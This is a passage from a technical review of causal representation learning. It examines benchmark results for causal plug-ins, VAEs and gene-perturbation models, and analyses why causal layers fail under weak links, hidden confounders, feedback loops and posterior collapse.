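Ding and colleagues argue that the gains come from structural constraints, not from replacing the architecture, since each backbone stays the same apart from the plug-in. Keeping the backbone fixed does rule out a change of backbone as the cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the constraints from that of the extra training and supervision. The ablation, which tested only one backbone, suggests that most of the improvement there came from these other changes or from a different set of queries.

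The paper reports uneven results. Some factual and counterfactual scores drop, for example with the contrastive modular backbone on Chemistry, and the paper concludes that the effect depends on the combination of backbone and task. It recommends choosing the plug-in separately for each backbone and expecting the most from it where the original model handles interventions badly.

A backbone's low starting score is a poor predictor of whether it benefits from a causal layer. Low scorers do benefit on Chemistry, where the four weakest backbones all gain and three of the four strongest lose. But on Physics, the likelihood-trained AE and VAE both start at 10.5%, and one gains 30.5 points while the other gains 2.5. On Shapes, the weakest backbone gets worse.

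Ding and colleagues say the main remaining limitations are strongly nonlinear systems and drift in long forecasts, and they propose extending the plug-in to larger predictive models such as JEPAs. To follow their advice, a user has to measure each backbone's counterfactual accuracy with and without the plug-in. That requires a simulator, or some other way to restart the same episode from an altered state.

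## Do other benchmarks and real systems show the same pattern?

The pattern largely holds. In other simulations, too, a model can get better at inferring variables or reconstructing images without getting better at predicting the effects of a change. In a real optical experiment, the tested methods mostly failed at the earlier step of recovering the factors. The best result for causal structure comes from gene data, where a causal decoder improved predictions for unseen combinations of interventions.

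### Setting a factor in the right units

The closest comparison is *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (October 2026), which shares four authors with the world-model plug-in. Ding and colleagues compared CausalVAE, ILCM and a new method on eight simulated tasks. They scored the learned graph, the predicted average outcome of setting a variable, and the counterfactual image for a particular case. Two of the tasks use dominoes. One has seven variables linked by equations (a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp), and the other uses a physics engine to simulate four dominoes falling.

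The new method starts with a VAE that has a label for every variable but no graph. It uses ordinary images to find which variables are linked, and interventions to find the direction of each link. It then fits linear equations and answers counterfactual queries by abduction, action and prediction, using each variable's residual as its noise term.

A calibration step comes between the VAE and the graph because a factor can track the right variable in the wrong units. Suppose a child variable always equals twice its parent, and the encoder outputs the child's true value but only 80% of the parent's. An equation fitted to these outputs makes the child 2.5 times the parent. If a user tries to set the parent to 2 by setting its factor to 2, the model predicts 5 for the child instead of 4, even though the graph is right and the equation fits the data perfectly.

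To prevent this, the method sets one variable at a time to a known value, checks that the variable reached it, and records an image. It then fits an increasing function for each factor:

$$T(z) = gz + b + w_1 \tanh(z - k_1) + w_2 \tanh(z - k_2) + \dots$$

The first two terms correct the scale and offset, and the others correct curvature. In the example, $T(z) = 1.25z$ is enough. The method keeps $g$ larger than the combined size of the weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, which makes $T$ invertible. $T$ has to be invertible because the decoder still takes the original codes as input. For the seven-variable dominoes, the calibration used 896 images to fit 49 numbers. The calibration can't separate two variables that the encoder has mixed, because it treats each factor on its own.

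### Large gaps and weak baselines

Each cell below lists results for the new method, CausalVAE and ILCM, in that order. The last two columns show squared errors in thousandths. The outcome errors exclude the variable that the intervention sets and come from the first of two test sets.

| Task | Graph errors | Average outcomes | Counterfactual images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominoes, equations | 4; 6; 6 | 8.6; 123.8; 123.7 | 1.47; 2.53; 9.01 |
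| Dominoes, physics | 0; 3; 2 | 6.2; 228.7; 162.4 | 0.88; 1.29; 5.71 |
| Pick and place | 0; 3; 5 | 1.8; 51.1; 58.1 | 1.12; 3.56; 7.03 |
| Balance | 6; 8; 4 | 2.1; 131.0; 104.1 | 2.18; 4.60; 15.48 |
| Gears | 7; 8; 5 | 0.7; 75.1; 101.3 | 0.94; 1.86; 8.19 |
| Spring | 9; 11; 17 | 5.3; 186.1; 234.1 | 2.38; 6.35; 3.26 |
| Seesaw | 5; 7; 8 | 4.3; 156.4; 95.2 | 8.26; 11.75; 5.23 |
| CausalWorld (robotics) | 4; 11; 16 | 4.8; 293.9; 124.2 | 5.26; 7.76; 9.66 |

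The new method's outcome errors are 14 to 103 times smaller than those of the better rival. Better causal structure probably doesn't explain most of this gap, because even a version of the new method with no causal arrows had smaller outcome errors than CausalVAE on five of the eight tasks, including 34.1 against 123.8 on the domino equations. CausalVAE must have had a more basic problem on those tasks, such as badly scaled factors or poor training.

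The graph scores are also odd. Ding and colleagues describe controlled versions of four tasks whose true graphs have 6 arrows (Dominoes), 5 (Pick and Place), 4 (Balance) and 5 (Gears). ILCM's error counts on the benchmark are the same four numbers. If the benchmark used the same graphs, ILCM did no better than a model that draws no arrows, and the new method did worse than that on Balance and Gears. Yet in the controlled versions, the same procedure recovered the Balance graph in seven of eight runs and drew no wrong arrows in eight runs on Gears. I can find no explanation for this discrepancy.

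Ding and colleagues give several caveats. The new method answers a run's queries only if it has settled the direction of every arrow. The error tables omit runs where it hasn't, instead of counting them as failures. The Balance errors match those of a control in which only one of two runs produced answers. Different methods may also have answered different sets of queries, so the tables don't measure how often each method would succeed from start to finish.

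Some of the baselines barely worked. In a diagnostic run on pick and place, ILCM's reconstructions had a higher error (0.0070) than using the average training image every time (0.0050). On the physical dominoes, an intervention to topple the first domino changed ILCM's image by less than 1/400 of the correct amount. Ding and colleagues say that this version was not an adequately trained baseline.

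The methods also had different training conditions. ILCM trained on before-and-after pairs for the physical dominoes, with a different simulation budget and a single random seed. In one paired test on the same scene, CausalVAE had 1,280 labelled images, compared with 512 for the new method. For Spring, Seesaw and CausalWorld, the paper doesn't report which variables the interventions set or over what range.

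A smaller experiment gives firmer evidence that interventions help to find the graph. On the seven-variable dominoes, 1,800 to 3,600 intervention images were enough to direct all six arrows correctly in three runs. The same number of extra ordinary images left all six undirected, as expected for a chain that fits equally well in reverse. Intervening on the variables in turn needed only 1,800 images in every run, and choosing targets actively had no advantage over this.

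### Better readings and pictures, but not better answers

Calibration improved the readings of variables much more than the predictions of how other variables would change. In three runs on the domino equations, it cut the reading error from 22.4 to 12.9 thousandths. The prediction error fell only from 5.5 to 5.0, and it rose in one of the runs. On Gears, calibration slightly improved the readings but raised the error for large interventions from 1.6 to 2.3. The retrained model from the previous section read the dominoes best, but its error for large interventions was three times the calibrated model's (20.4 against 6.5).

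When Ding and colleagues retrained CausalVAE's decoder on ordinary images of the physical dominoes, its reconstructions improved, but its counterfactual image error rose from 1.29 to 2.27. This may be because interventions produce combinations of factors that ordinary images rarely contain, so a decoder tuned to ordinary images handles them worse.

For the new method, the same kind of retraining on the domino equations cut the counterfactual image error from 2.25 to 1.06. The predicted states were identical before and after, so the whole gain came from how the decoder rendered them. The original decoder had also changed the appearance of variables that the intervention could not affect, even though their values in the latent code stayed fixed.

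A serious mistake can also have little effect on image error. When Ding and colleagues removed the residuals, and with them the abduction step, the error in the other variables' codes rose almost twelvefold, from 24 to 280, while the image error rose by only 18%.

Keeping the residuals did not always help, though. Each physical domino either falls (1) or stands (0), and additive residuals suit binary variables badly. Suppose the second domino falls in 30% of cases when the first stands and always when the first falls. If both stand, the second domino's residual is $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$. Had the first fallen, the model would predict $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ for the second, which is neither standing nor fallen. Dropping the residual gives the right answer, 1. But if the second domino fell by itself and the counterfactual leaves the first standing, keeping the residual correctly gives 1, while dropping it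 gives 0.3.

The errors show the same trade-off. Keeping the residuals lowered the image error from 1.28 to 1.00 for queries about holding a domino upright, but raised it from 0.48 to 0.85 for queries about knocking one over. CausalVAE had errors of 1.05 and 1.52 respectively, so it beat the version without residuals only on the upright queries.

### Three tests for images without a known answer

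Ding and colleagues could compare each picture with a simulator's rerun of the same case. That isn't possible for photographs, so researchers often check composition, reversibility and effectiveness instead, as Rasal and colleagues do for handwritten digits and faces.

The composition check, in which the model is told to change nothing, detects lost detail but can't detect a wrong response to a command to change something. A model can pass the reversibility check by ignoring both the command to make a change and the command to undo it. It can also pass by making an unwanted change and then reversing it, such as lengthening someone's hair when it adds glasses and shortening it again when it removes them.

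An effectiveness score is only as reliable as the predictor used to detect the requested attribute. It is also weak evidence that the image still shows the same case, since a model asked for a 7 could generate an unrelated 7 and still score well.

DiffSCM, an earlier diffusion model, shows why one needs to measure composition, reversibility and effectiveness together. Rasal and colleagues used it to change the digit in an image. It had the best reversibility score of the six models compared and the second-best composition score, but only 17% of its outputs showed the requested digit. Their own models reached at least 97%. Strengthening the command in one of them raised effectiveness from 97.5% to 99.9% but multiplied the composition error by 3.5.

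VAEs show a similar conflict. A hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables, reconstructed digits almost perfectly, with a composition error of 0.008 compared with 1.81 for an ordinary VAE. But when the command changed a digit's slant, the hierarchical VAE's slant error was a third higher than the ordinary VAE's.

### A light tunnel with known causes

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (February 2025) replaced simulated scenes with an optical experiment. A light source shines through two rotating polarizers towards a camera, and sensors measure the light and the polarizers' angles. The experimenters control the five true factors that a method should recover: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of the two polarizers.

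The images are simple. The light's colour affects pixel values almost linearly until the camera overexposes, and the polarizers dim the light according to the angle between them. Reflections reveal each polarizer's individual angle. An ordinary supervised network recovered all five quantities from the images, so the images contain enough information to determine them.

The study tested three methods, of which only CITRIS is a VAE. The other two have no image decoder and learn by comparing examples. One compares ordinary data with data from interventions, and the other compares different measurements of the same event.

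The method that used interventions had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.29 on the real images. MCC pairs each true factor with a learned one and averages the strength of the correlations, so 1 is perfect. Its graphs averaged 7.6 errors across ten pairs of variables. On images from a noiseless simulator of the tunnel, MCC rose to 0.89 and the graph errors fell to 2. The study concludes that this method is very sensitive to noise in the images.

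The method that compared measurements recovered the three colours when it had both images and light readings. It failed to recover the polarizer angles from the images, even when it also had sensor readings that were almost exact copies of the angles. The study's hypothesis is that the images encode the angles in a way that is hard to learn without labels.

CITRIS did badly on both real and simulated images. The average $R^2$ between its blocks and the factors they should represent was 0.09 on the real images and 0.12 on the simulated ones, compared with 0.96 on the teapot videos in its original paper. The experimenters first checked their code on the original synthetic data and then searched widely over training settings. However, they left out one score that the original work used to choose among models, because computing it requires the true factors. They suspect that a failure in one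 of CITRIS's several parts spoils the others.

The experiment tests whether methods can recover factors from real measurements. It can't test assumptions about real causal relations, because the experimenters chose how the five inputs are related.

### CausalVerse: present but mixed

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark of rendered scenes with known causes. It has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes, which include people in rooms, physics experiments, robots and traffic. All the methods compared used the same VAE architecture. The table gives average scores on three image scenes. $R^2$ measures how well the learned factors, taken together, predict the true ones.

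| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised network, trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

A high $R^2$ with a low MCC means the information is present but mixed. For example, rotating two independent factors by 45 degrees leaves $R^2$ at 1 but lowers MCC to 0.71. The low MCC is less surprising for Contrastive Learning and Multiview, which are designed to recover only blocks of factors.

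Results on videos were worse. Across two scenes and five methods, MCC ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and iVAE scored 0.19 on both scenes.

These data do not meet every method's assumptions. Sufficient Change needs more than twice as many environments as changing factors, and the original scenes offered only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. When they gave it wrong environment labels instead, $R^2$ fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. The theory's requirements therefore seem to be real, but a user would have to know in advance whether the data meet them. The comparison didn't include CausalVAE, and none of these scores measures the response to an intervention.

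### Gene perturbations

Cell biology experiments provide many real interventions. In one widely used experiment, which the papers below call Norman, researchers used CRISPR to change the activity of one or two chosen genes in leukaemia cells and measured the expression of thousands of genes in each cell. The data contain 8,907 untreated cells, 105 single perturbations and 131 double perturbations.

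Zhang, Squires and colleagues proposed the discrepancy-VAE in 2023, together with their theorem on soft interventions. The model learns from untreated cells and cells with one perturbed gene, then predicts the effect of perturbing two genes. Its encoder turns an untreated cell's expression profile into noise terms, and a learned acyclic graph turns the noise into factors. Another network takes the name of the perturbed gene, selects a factor and shifts it. The change passes to the factor's descendants in the graph, and the decoder produces the expression profile of a perturbed cell. For a double perturbation, the model applies both shifts.

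Nobody measures the same cell before and after perturbation, so training compares populations of cells. It reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the distributions of generated and real perturbed cells.

de la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, changed the encoder to make the factors easier to interpret. Their version, SENA, first groups genes by known biological processes and then builds the factors from those groups. With 105 factors, its MMD on the 131 unseen double perturbations was 1.58, against 1.60 for the original. With 5 factors, the scores were 2.60 and 2.53. The biological grouping therefore cost little accuracy but didn't consistently improve it. A stricter version that blocked all other genes from each group did worse at every size.

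Both models used few of their factors. With 35 or more available, the original assigned all the perturbations to only 8 or 9, and more than half of them to just one or two. Perturbations that share a factor can differ only in the size of the shift, so the model treats many different genes almost as different doses of the same drug. Most factors also had no intervention, although the identifiability theorem requires at least one for each. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the use of so few factors to the assumption that each perturbation targets a single factor, since one gene usually takes part in several biological processes.

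They also looked for known biology in SENA's graph. One arrow runs from a factor linked to hydrogen peroxide production to one linked to the growth of cells that line blood vessels, and earlier research had found such an effect. This match is weak support for the arrow, because they interpreted the arrow after training and the data came from leukaemia cells, not blood vessels.

### When the causal decoder helped

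*Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) keeps the discrepancy-VAE's causal decoder but gives the encoder a network of known links among genes, proteins and biological processes. The paper compares this model, GraCE-VAE, with a version that has the same encoder but an ordinary decoder. The scores below are $R^2$ on the genes that respond to each perturbation, averaged over ten runs. The single-gene scores are for new cells with perturbations that were in the training data, while none of the double perturbations were in that data.

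| Model | Seen single perturbations | Unseen double perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GraCE-VAE | 0.945 | 0.785 |
| Same encoder, ordinary decoder | 0.949 | 0.717 |
| Discrepancy-VAE with pathway data as extra inputs | 0.934 | 0.784 |
| Discrepancy-VAE | 0.902 | 0.738 |
| SENA | 0.838 | 0.664 |

The ordinary decoder was slightly better on familiar perturbations and clearly worse on new combinations. Causal structure should close this gap on new combinations, and the difference of 0.068 is about three standard errors. This result is stronger evidence that a causal component helps than the ablation of the world-model plug-in, which kept most of its gain without the causal branch.

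The network of biological links mattered less for new combinations, where adding pathway data to the original model's input gave almost the same score, 0.784. SENA's low score conflicts with its own paper, where it roughly matched the discrepancy-VAE, although the two papers used different metrics.

However, a much simpler method, adding the effects of the two single perturbations, may predict double perturbations well. Suppose that perturbing one gene raises the expression of a third gene by 2 units, and perturbing another raises it by 3. This additive baseline predicts a rise of 5 units when both are perturbed. If the true rise is 5.5, a more complicated model can improve on the baseline only by accounting for the remaining 0.5 units.

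Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested several neural networks against this additive rule on double perturbations from the same experiment, and none beat it. Their study didn't include the discrepancy-VAE or its successors, and the main comparisons for SENA and GraCE-VAE don't include the additive rule. So although the causal decoder improved on an ordinary decoder, it may still do no better than the additive rule.

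### What an unseen perturbation can reveal

A model that correctly predicts the result for a new pair of genes can extend what it learned to an intervention outside its training data, but it may not have found the real factors. In the earlier example, $z_2 = z_1 + e_2$, and one experiment raises $z_1$ by 1 while another raises $z_2$ by 1. The alternative description used $a = z_2$ and $b = z_2 - z_1$, with an arrow from $b$ to $a$.

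If both experiments happen together, the first model predicts that $z_1$ rises by 1 and $z_2$ by 2. The second predicts that $a$ rises by 2 and $b$ by 1, which translates back to the same changes in $z_1$ and $z_2$. Both models predict the unseen double perturbation correctly, although they differ in their factors and in the arrow.

The tests also cover only interventional queries. They compare one population of cells with another, so they can't check what would have happened to a particular cell.

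## Why does the approach fail when causal structure is weak or does not fit the model?

A causal layer gives wrong answers when its latent factors, or the arrows between them, leave out something the answer depends on. A link may be too weak for the encoder to detect, the real system may contain feedback that a DAG cannot represent, or the backbone may have discarded a variable before the causal layer could use it. Experiments have shown some of these failures, while others follow from the equations but have not been tested in trained models.

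### Links too weak to detect

Suppose an arrow of weight 0.1 runs from $z_1$ to $z_2$. Shifting $z_1$ by 3 then moves $z_2$ by only 0.3. If the encoder's estimate of $z_2$ has a typical error of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of about 0.7, which hides the effect in any single before-and-after pair. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the error to 0.07, and the effect becomes clear. If the change passes through another arrow of the same weight, it shrinks to 0.03, and detecting it with the same certainty takes 10,000 pairs.

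Averaging removes only errors that vary independently from image to image. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding and colleagues intervened on the second variable of a simulated domino chain, which cannot affect the first. In one run, the encoder's readings of the two variables still had a correlation of 0.1523 across 1,800 images, more than six times the standard error. The reading of one variable probably depends slightly on the appearance of the other. Because the correlation was just above the cutoff of 0.15, the link between the variables stayed undirected even after 10,800 intervention images.

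Cutoffs that guard against false responses can also cause the method to reverse weak links or leave them undirected. In the example, if $z_1$ and the noise in $z_2$ have variance 1 and both readings have an error of 0.5, the correlation between the readings is 0.08. When the domino method has enough data from interventions on only one of two linked variables, its simpler rule treats a correlation of 0.10 or less as evidence for the opposite arrow, so it would reverse this link. A stricter rule, which requires the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed about 0.42, would leave the link undirected, although it recovered the whole domino graph in eight of eight runs, against four of eight for the simpler rule. Ding and colleagues did not vary the strength of the links, so these runs do not show how quickly performance falls as links weaken.

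Image noise may cause similar trouble outside simulations. In the optical experiment, the method that learned from interventions was run from five random starting points and returned very different graphs. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* suggests that, because of noise, the method had too little statistical power to detect the interventions.

Training can also fail to learn weak links. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a method for choosing experiments when the graph is already known. In one of its test systems, a variable equals 0.2 times the square of another. One run ended with a loss of 1.73 for that equation, compared with 0.02 to 0.22 for the other runs. The network may have started with weights near zero, where the gradient for a squared relation is almost zero, and never moved away. Or the method may have stopped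 experimenting on the cause too early.

A missing arrow does more harm than an extra one. With enough interventions, a network can learn to give a false parent a weight near zero, but it cannot use a parent that the graph leaves out. Even so, a missing arrow may barely change retrieval scores. In our example, a model without the arrow misplaces $z_2$ by 0.3 but still ranks the true future first unless another candidate is about as close to its prediction.

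### Undirected links and hidden common causes

Observational data may not be enough to determine the direction of even a strong causal link. The method in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) provably recovers a graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. For a chain of seven variables, the class contains seven graphs, one for each variable that could be the root, the variable with no cause in the graph.

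Picking a graph arbitrarily from the class can be useless. On the seven-variable dominoes, Ding and colleagues tried a graph chosen by a fixed rule. The average error in the variables' counterfactual values was 0.70, the same as for a model that passed on no changes, compared with 0.17 for the true graph.

Hidden common causes are harder to notice because the fit can look perfect. Most of the models in this field assume independent noise terms, a condition that Komanduri and colleagues call causal sufficiency. Under that assumption, an arrow is the only way to explain a correlation between two factors. Suppose a hidden variable $h$ affects both:

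$$z_1 = h + e_1, \qquad z_2 = h + e_2$$

If all three sources are standard normal, the best linear equation is $z_2 = 0.5z_1$ plus noise, and that noise is independent of $z_1$. The model passes every check on observational data. After a shift of 3 in $z_1$, it predicts that $z_2$ rises by 1.5, but the true change is zero.

In the simulations in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026), hidden common causes sharply increased the errors of two methods. Their average error scores were 0.1 and 0.25 without hidden causes, but both were about 22 at the highest density of hidden causes. Another method scored between 4.5 and 8.3 throughout, so it handled hidden causes better but did worse when there were none.

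There is less direct evidence for image models. FlexCausal, by Jin and colleagues, and the domino method both assume causal sufficiency. The CANDLE images could have provided a test. Their factors do not affect one another, so the correct graph among them has no arrows, but the background constrains them jointly. For example, a large object may not fit into some indoor scenes. Ong and colleagues considered graph errors unsuitable for this dataset and did not report them, but counting the learned arrows would have helped to show how often a shared background is mistaken for a causal link.

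### Why gravity does not fit into one acyclic matrix

With gravity, the form of the causal layer is the problem. The position $x_1$ of one body affects the velocity $v_2$ of another, which changes that body's position $x_2$. This in turn affects the first body's velocity $v_1$, which changes $x_1$:

$$x_1 \to v_2 \to x_2 \to v_1 \to x_1$$

A single matrix over these four variables contains a loop, so its acyclicity penalty cannot be zero. In Ding and colleagues' world-model plug-in, the penalty for a loop of four arrows, each with weight $w$, is about $w^8/6$, which is 0.17 for $w = 1$ but only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for $w = 0.1$. Training therefore strongly discourages loops with large weights but may leave those with small weights in place.

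A graph unrolled over time avoids the conflict by treating each variable at each time step as a separate node. The loop becomes a path that only runs forward:

$$x_1(t) \to v_2(t+1) \to x_2(t+2) \to v_1(t+3) \to x_1(t+4)$$

If $W$ contains the effects of one step's variables on the next step's, the matrix for the two steps together is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & W \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its square is zero whatever $W$ contains, so the acyclicity penalty is zero too. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) uses this idea by learning one graph within a time step and another between steps, where a factor can affect its own next value. On simulated data whose noise varied between environments, the method recovered both graphs accurately for four combinations of graph types. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews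 other methods, which allow loops directly.

In the step-by-step equations behind the gravity template, every effect takes one step. The plug-in's matrix describes the graph within a single frame, so the correct graph has no edges. Positions and velocities in the same frame can still be correlated because they share causes in earlier frames. Those earlier states are hidden common causes for a layer that receives only the current frame.

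An arrow fitted to such a correlation would act too early. Suppose the layer has an arrow of weight 0.1 from $x_1$ to $v_2$. Shifting the first body by 3 immediately changes $v_2$ by 0.3, and the transition network then adds the pull of gravity from the body's new position. The model would count the effect twice unless fine-tuning had trained the transition network to compensate.

All this weakens the claim that the learned matrix recovers physical law. Three bodies in a plane have six position coordinates and six velocity coordinates. The gravity template generally has 42 nonzero entries: 6 links from velocities to positions and 36 gravity links from positions to velocities. An acyclic matrix can keep at most 36 of the 42, and only if it drops at least five of the six links from velocities to positions. If it keeps all six, it can keep at most 15 of the gravity links.

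The template also uses absolute values, so bodies that repelled each other with the same strength would produce the same plot. Under inverse-square gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies makes the link between them an eighth as strong, but the matrix has one fixed number for each link. The broad agreement that Ding and colleagues report could partly reflect correlations within frames. Comparing the template with the derivatives of the trained transition network would be more informative, since that network does predict the next state from the current one.

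The predictions can be good even when the matrix is poor, because the transition network can compute gravity without the causal layer. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that the matrix is right.

### What the backbone passes on

The plug-in's equations assume that the latent state has a separate block for each object, but the AE and VAE backbones encode the whole scene as one vector, which may mix objects. Suppose two coordinates are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the positions of two bodies. Adding 3 to the first coordinate alone moves both bodies by 1.5, when the user wanted to move one body by 3. The causal branch could separate the bodies internally, but its reconstruction loss pulls its output towards the mixed coordinates.

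The published scores only weakly support this explanation. Backbones with separate object vectors gained an average of 6.4 points on Chemistry and 5.9 on Shapes, while single-vector backbones gained about 0.2 and −0.1. The two groups gained about the same on Physics and Cubes. Leaving out one unusual backbone each for Chemistry and Shapes nearly removes the difference on those tasks.

Contrastive backbones may also be weak because they have no decoder, so nothing requires their latent state to contain everything in the image. The loss measures prediction error in latent space, so an encoder can lower it by leaving out a variable that is hard to predict, as long as different states remain far enough apart. On Physics, the plug-in improved contrastive backbones by 5.0 points on average and likelihood-trained ones by 17.6. Contrastive backbones also gained less on Shapes, but they gained more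 on Chemistry and Cubes, so the type of loss alone doesn't predict whether the plug-in helps.

A frozen encoder can also lack a variable that the causal layer needs. If it receives only one frame, two scenes with the same positions and opposite velocities produce the same latent state, so the causal branch's best estimate of each velocity may be just the average. The theorem for the plug-in does not apply in that case, because it assumes that the encoder has lost nothing important. Ke and colleagues built a version of their block-pushing task with a similar difficulty, in which a block's appearance does not reveal its weight and the model has to infer it from interactions.

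The published results don't show whether this happened on Physics. Ding and colleagues don't report how many frames one observation contains or how accurately the alignment head recovered velocity. Without the plug-in, their backbones found the true future in 70–98% of factual queries one step ahead but only 1–25% at five steps. Missing velocities could produce that drop, but so could errors that build up over the forecast.

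Such errors can grow quickly. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.5 and adds 0.1, the total is 0.1 after one step, 1.3 after five and 11.3 after ten. In Ding and colleagues' equations for multi-step forecasts, only the starting state passes through the causal branch. The transition network then works from its own predictions, so the causal layer cannot correct them. The falling factual scores support the general concern about long forecasts, but the paper has no counterfactual scores for longer horizons.

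The gate between the backbone and the causal branch may add a further problem. In an optional version, its weight falls when the causal branch's output is far from the original latent state. The factor is

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\tau - \delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the two states. With $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$, $g$ is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 but only 0.0003 at a distance of 3. This protects the model from bad output, but if a user intervenes inside the causal branch, a large intervention would look just like bad output and the gate would block it. The paper doesn't report whether the main experiments used this version.

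### Training without state labels

When the simulator's states are unavailable, Ding and colleagues switch off the alignment loss and drop the other terms that depend on the state. Leaving out the weights, the remaining objective is essentially

$$\|\tilde z_t - z_t\|^2 + \text{KL}(q(e \mid z_t) \,\|\, N(0, I)) + \text{tr}(\exp(A \circ A)) - d$$

where $d$ is the number of factors. The branch has to reproduce the backbone's latent state, keep its noise close to standard normal and avoid loops. An empty graph can do all three as well as the true graph. In the three-variable chain, the causal layer multiplies the noise by $(I - A^T)^{-1}$. If we set $A$ to zero and let the branch's decoder do that multiplication, the output and the noise stay the same and the acyclicity penalty is still zero.

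So this objective does not favor the true graph, and a user would not know which coordinate to shift. Yang and colleagues used labels in CausalVAE for a related reason, writing that unsupervised learning of the model "might be infeasible". According to Ong and colleagues, training the graph and the networks together in practice often settles on an empty graph too early, even with linear equations.

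Removing the alignment loss in the plug-in's ablation sharply reduced factual retrieval, but this result may understate the problem. The training objective also contains priors that depend on the simulator's state, and these were probably still active, because Ding and colleagues describe each ablation as changing one component. If so, the paper contains no Physics result for training without any state labels.

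Differences between environments can sometimes take the place of labels, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains, but the plug-in does not use them.

### Factors that the decoder ignores

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for some latent coordinate for every input, and the decoder ignores that coordinate. Factors with little influence on the image are the most vulnerable. Suppose a factor changes one pixel's value with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the decoder's pixel noise has a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. This noise already allows for more variation than the pixel has, so the best linear decoder gives the factor zero weight. Encoding the factor would then add to the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction.

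The model is less likely to miss a factor that changes many pixels together, because the pixels' variances add up. It is therefore especially likely to miss small objects. For CANDLE, Ong and colleagues added a reconstruction loss for the area around the object so that every model would encode small objects.

When a user sets a collapsed factor to a new value, the causal layer can still update the factor's children while the part of the image that should show the factor stays the same. Ding and colleagues found something similar with ILCM on the pick-and-place task. ILCM gave nearly identical codes to different images, and its readings explained at most 4% of the variance in any variable. It still passed checks that a null command changed nothing and that the target factor took the value they set. The result comes from a single training run, and they don't report whether the codes matched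 the prior, so this is not a confirmed case of posterior collapse.

Collapse might also explain why, on Physics, both AE world-model backbones gained much more from the plug-in than either VAE backbone. If the VAE encoders had already lost some variables, the causal branch could not have recovered them. The paper does not report the KL divergence of individual coordinates, which would help test this explanation.

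### Controls that would expose each failure

The most basic control removes the causal layer and keeps everything else, including the simulator's states and the extra fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues ran something close to this only for the contrastive GNN. The control is most important for the likelihood-trained AE and GNN, because they gained the most on Physics.

Replacing the graph with a shuffled or empty one tests whether the particular arrows matter. Ding and colleagues did this in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, keeping the visual model and the type of equation fixed. The table gives the average error in the counterfactual values of the variables:

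| Task | True graph | Graph learned with interventions | Shuffled graph | No propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominoes | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Pick and place | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Balance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Gears | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The arrows matter in this system. A shuffled graph can contain some correct arrows by chance, which may be why it did better than no propagation on every task. A similar test of the world-model plug-in would require separate fine-tuning for each graph. Otherwise, the transition network would receive unfamiliar inputs, and the scores could fall for that reason alone.

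A null intervention shifts a variable by zero, so the true counterfactual future is the factual future. If both metrics are computed with the same wrong candidates, CF-H@1 should equal one-step factual H@1, and a large gap would point to a fault in the model or the test. A model that ignores every intervention also passes this test, as the ILCM example shows. Experimenters should therefore increase the shift in small steps and check that the prediction changes by the same amount as the simulator's output.

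Non-descendants of the changed variable should stay the same in both the latent code and the output. To check the output for the dominoes, Ding and colleagues trained a separate network to read the variables from images. They trained it on images in which each variable varied independently, so it couldn't learn to guess one from another. For large interventions, the average false change in non-descendants, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.156 with the original decoder and 0.018 with the retrained one.

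For gravity, the unrolled graph makes this check more specific. If someone moves one body, the other body's velocity should change after one short time step, but its position should hardly change until the next step.

The remaining failures need more targeted tests. A simulator could vary the weight of one link from 0 to 1 to find where a method stops detecting it. It could also add a hidden common cause of known strength, then intervene on one of the two affected factors to reveal any false arrow between them. One can test whether a frozen encoder has kept velocity by training a small network to predict velocity from the latent state. One can check for posterior collapse by averaging each coordinate's KL divergence over the data and looking for values close to zero.
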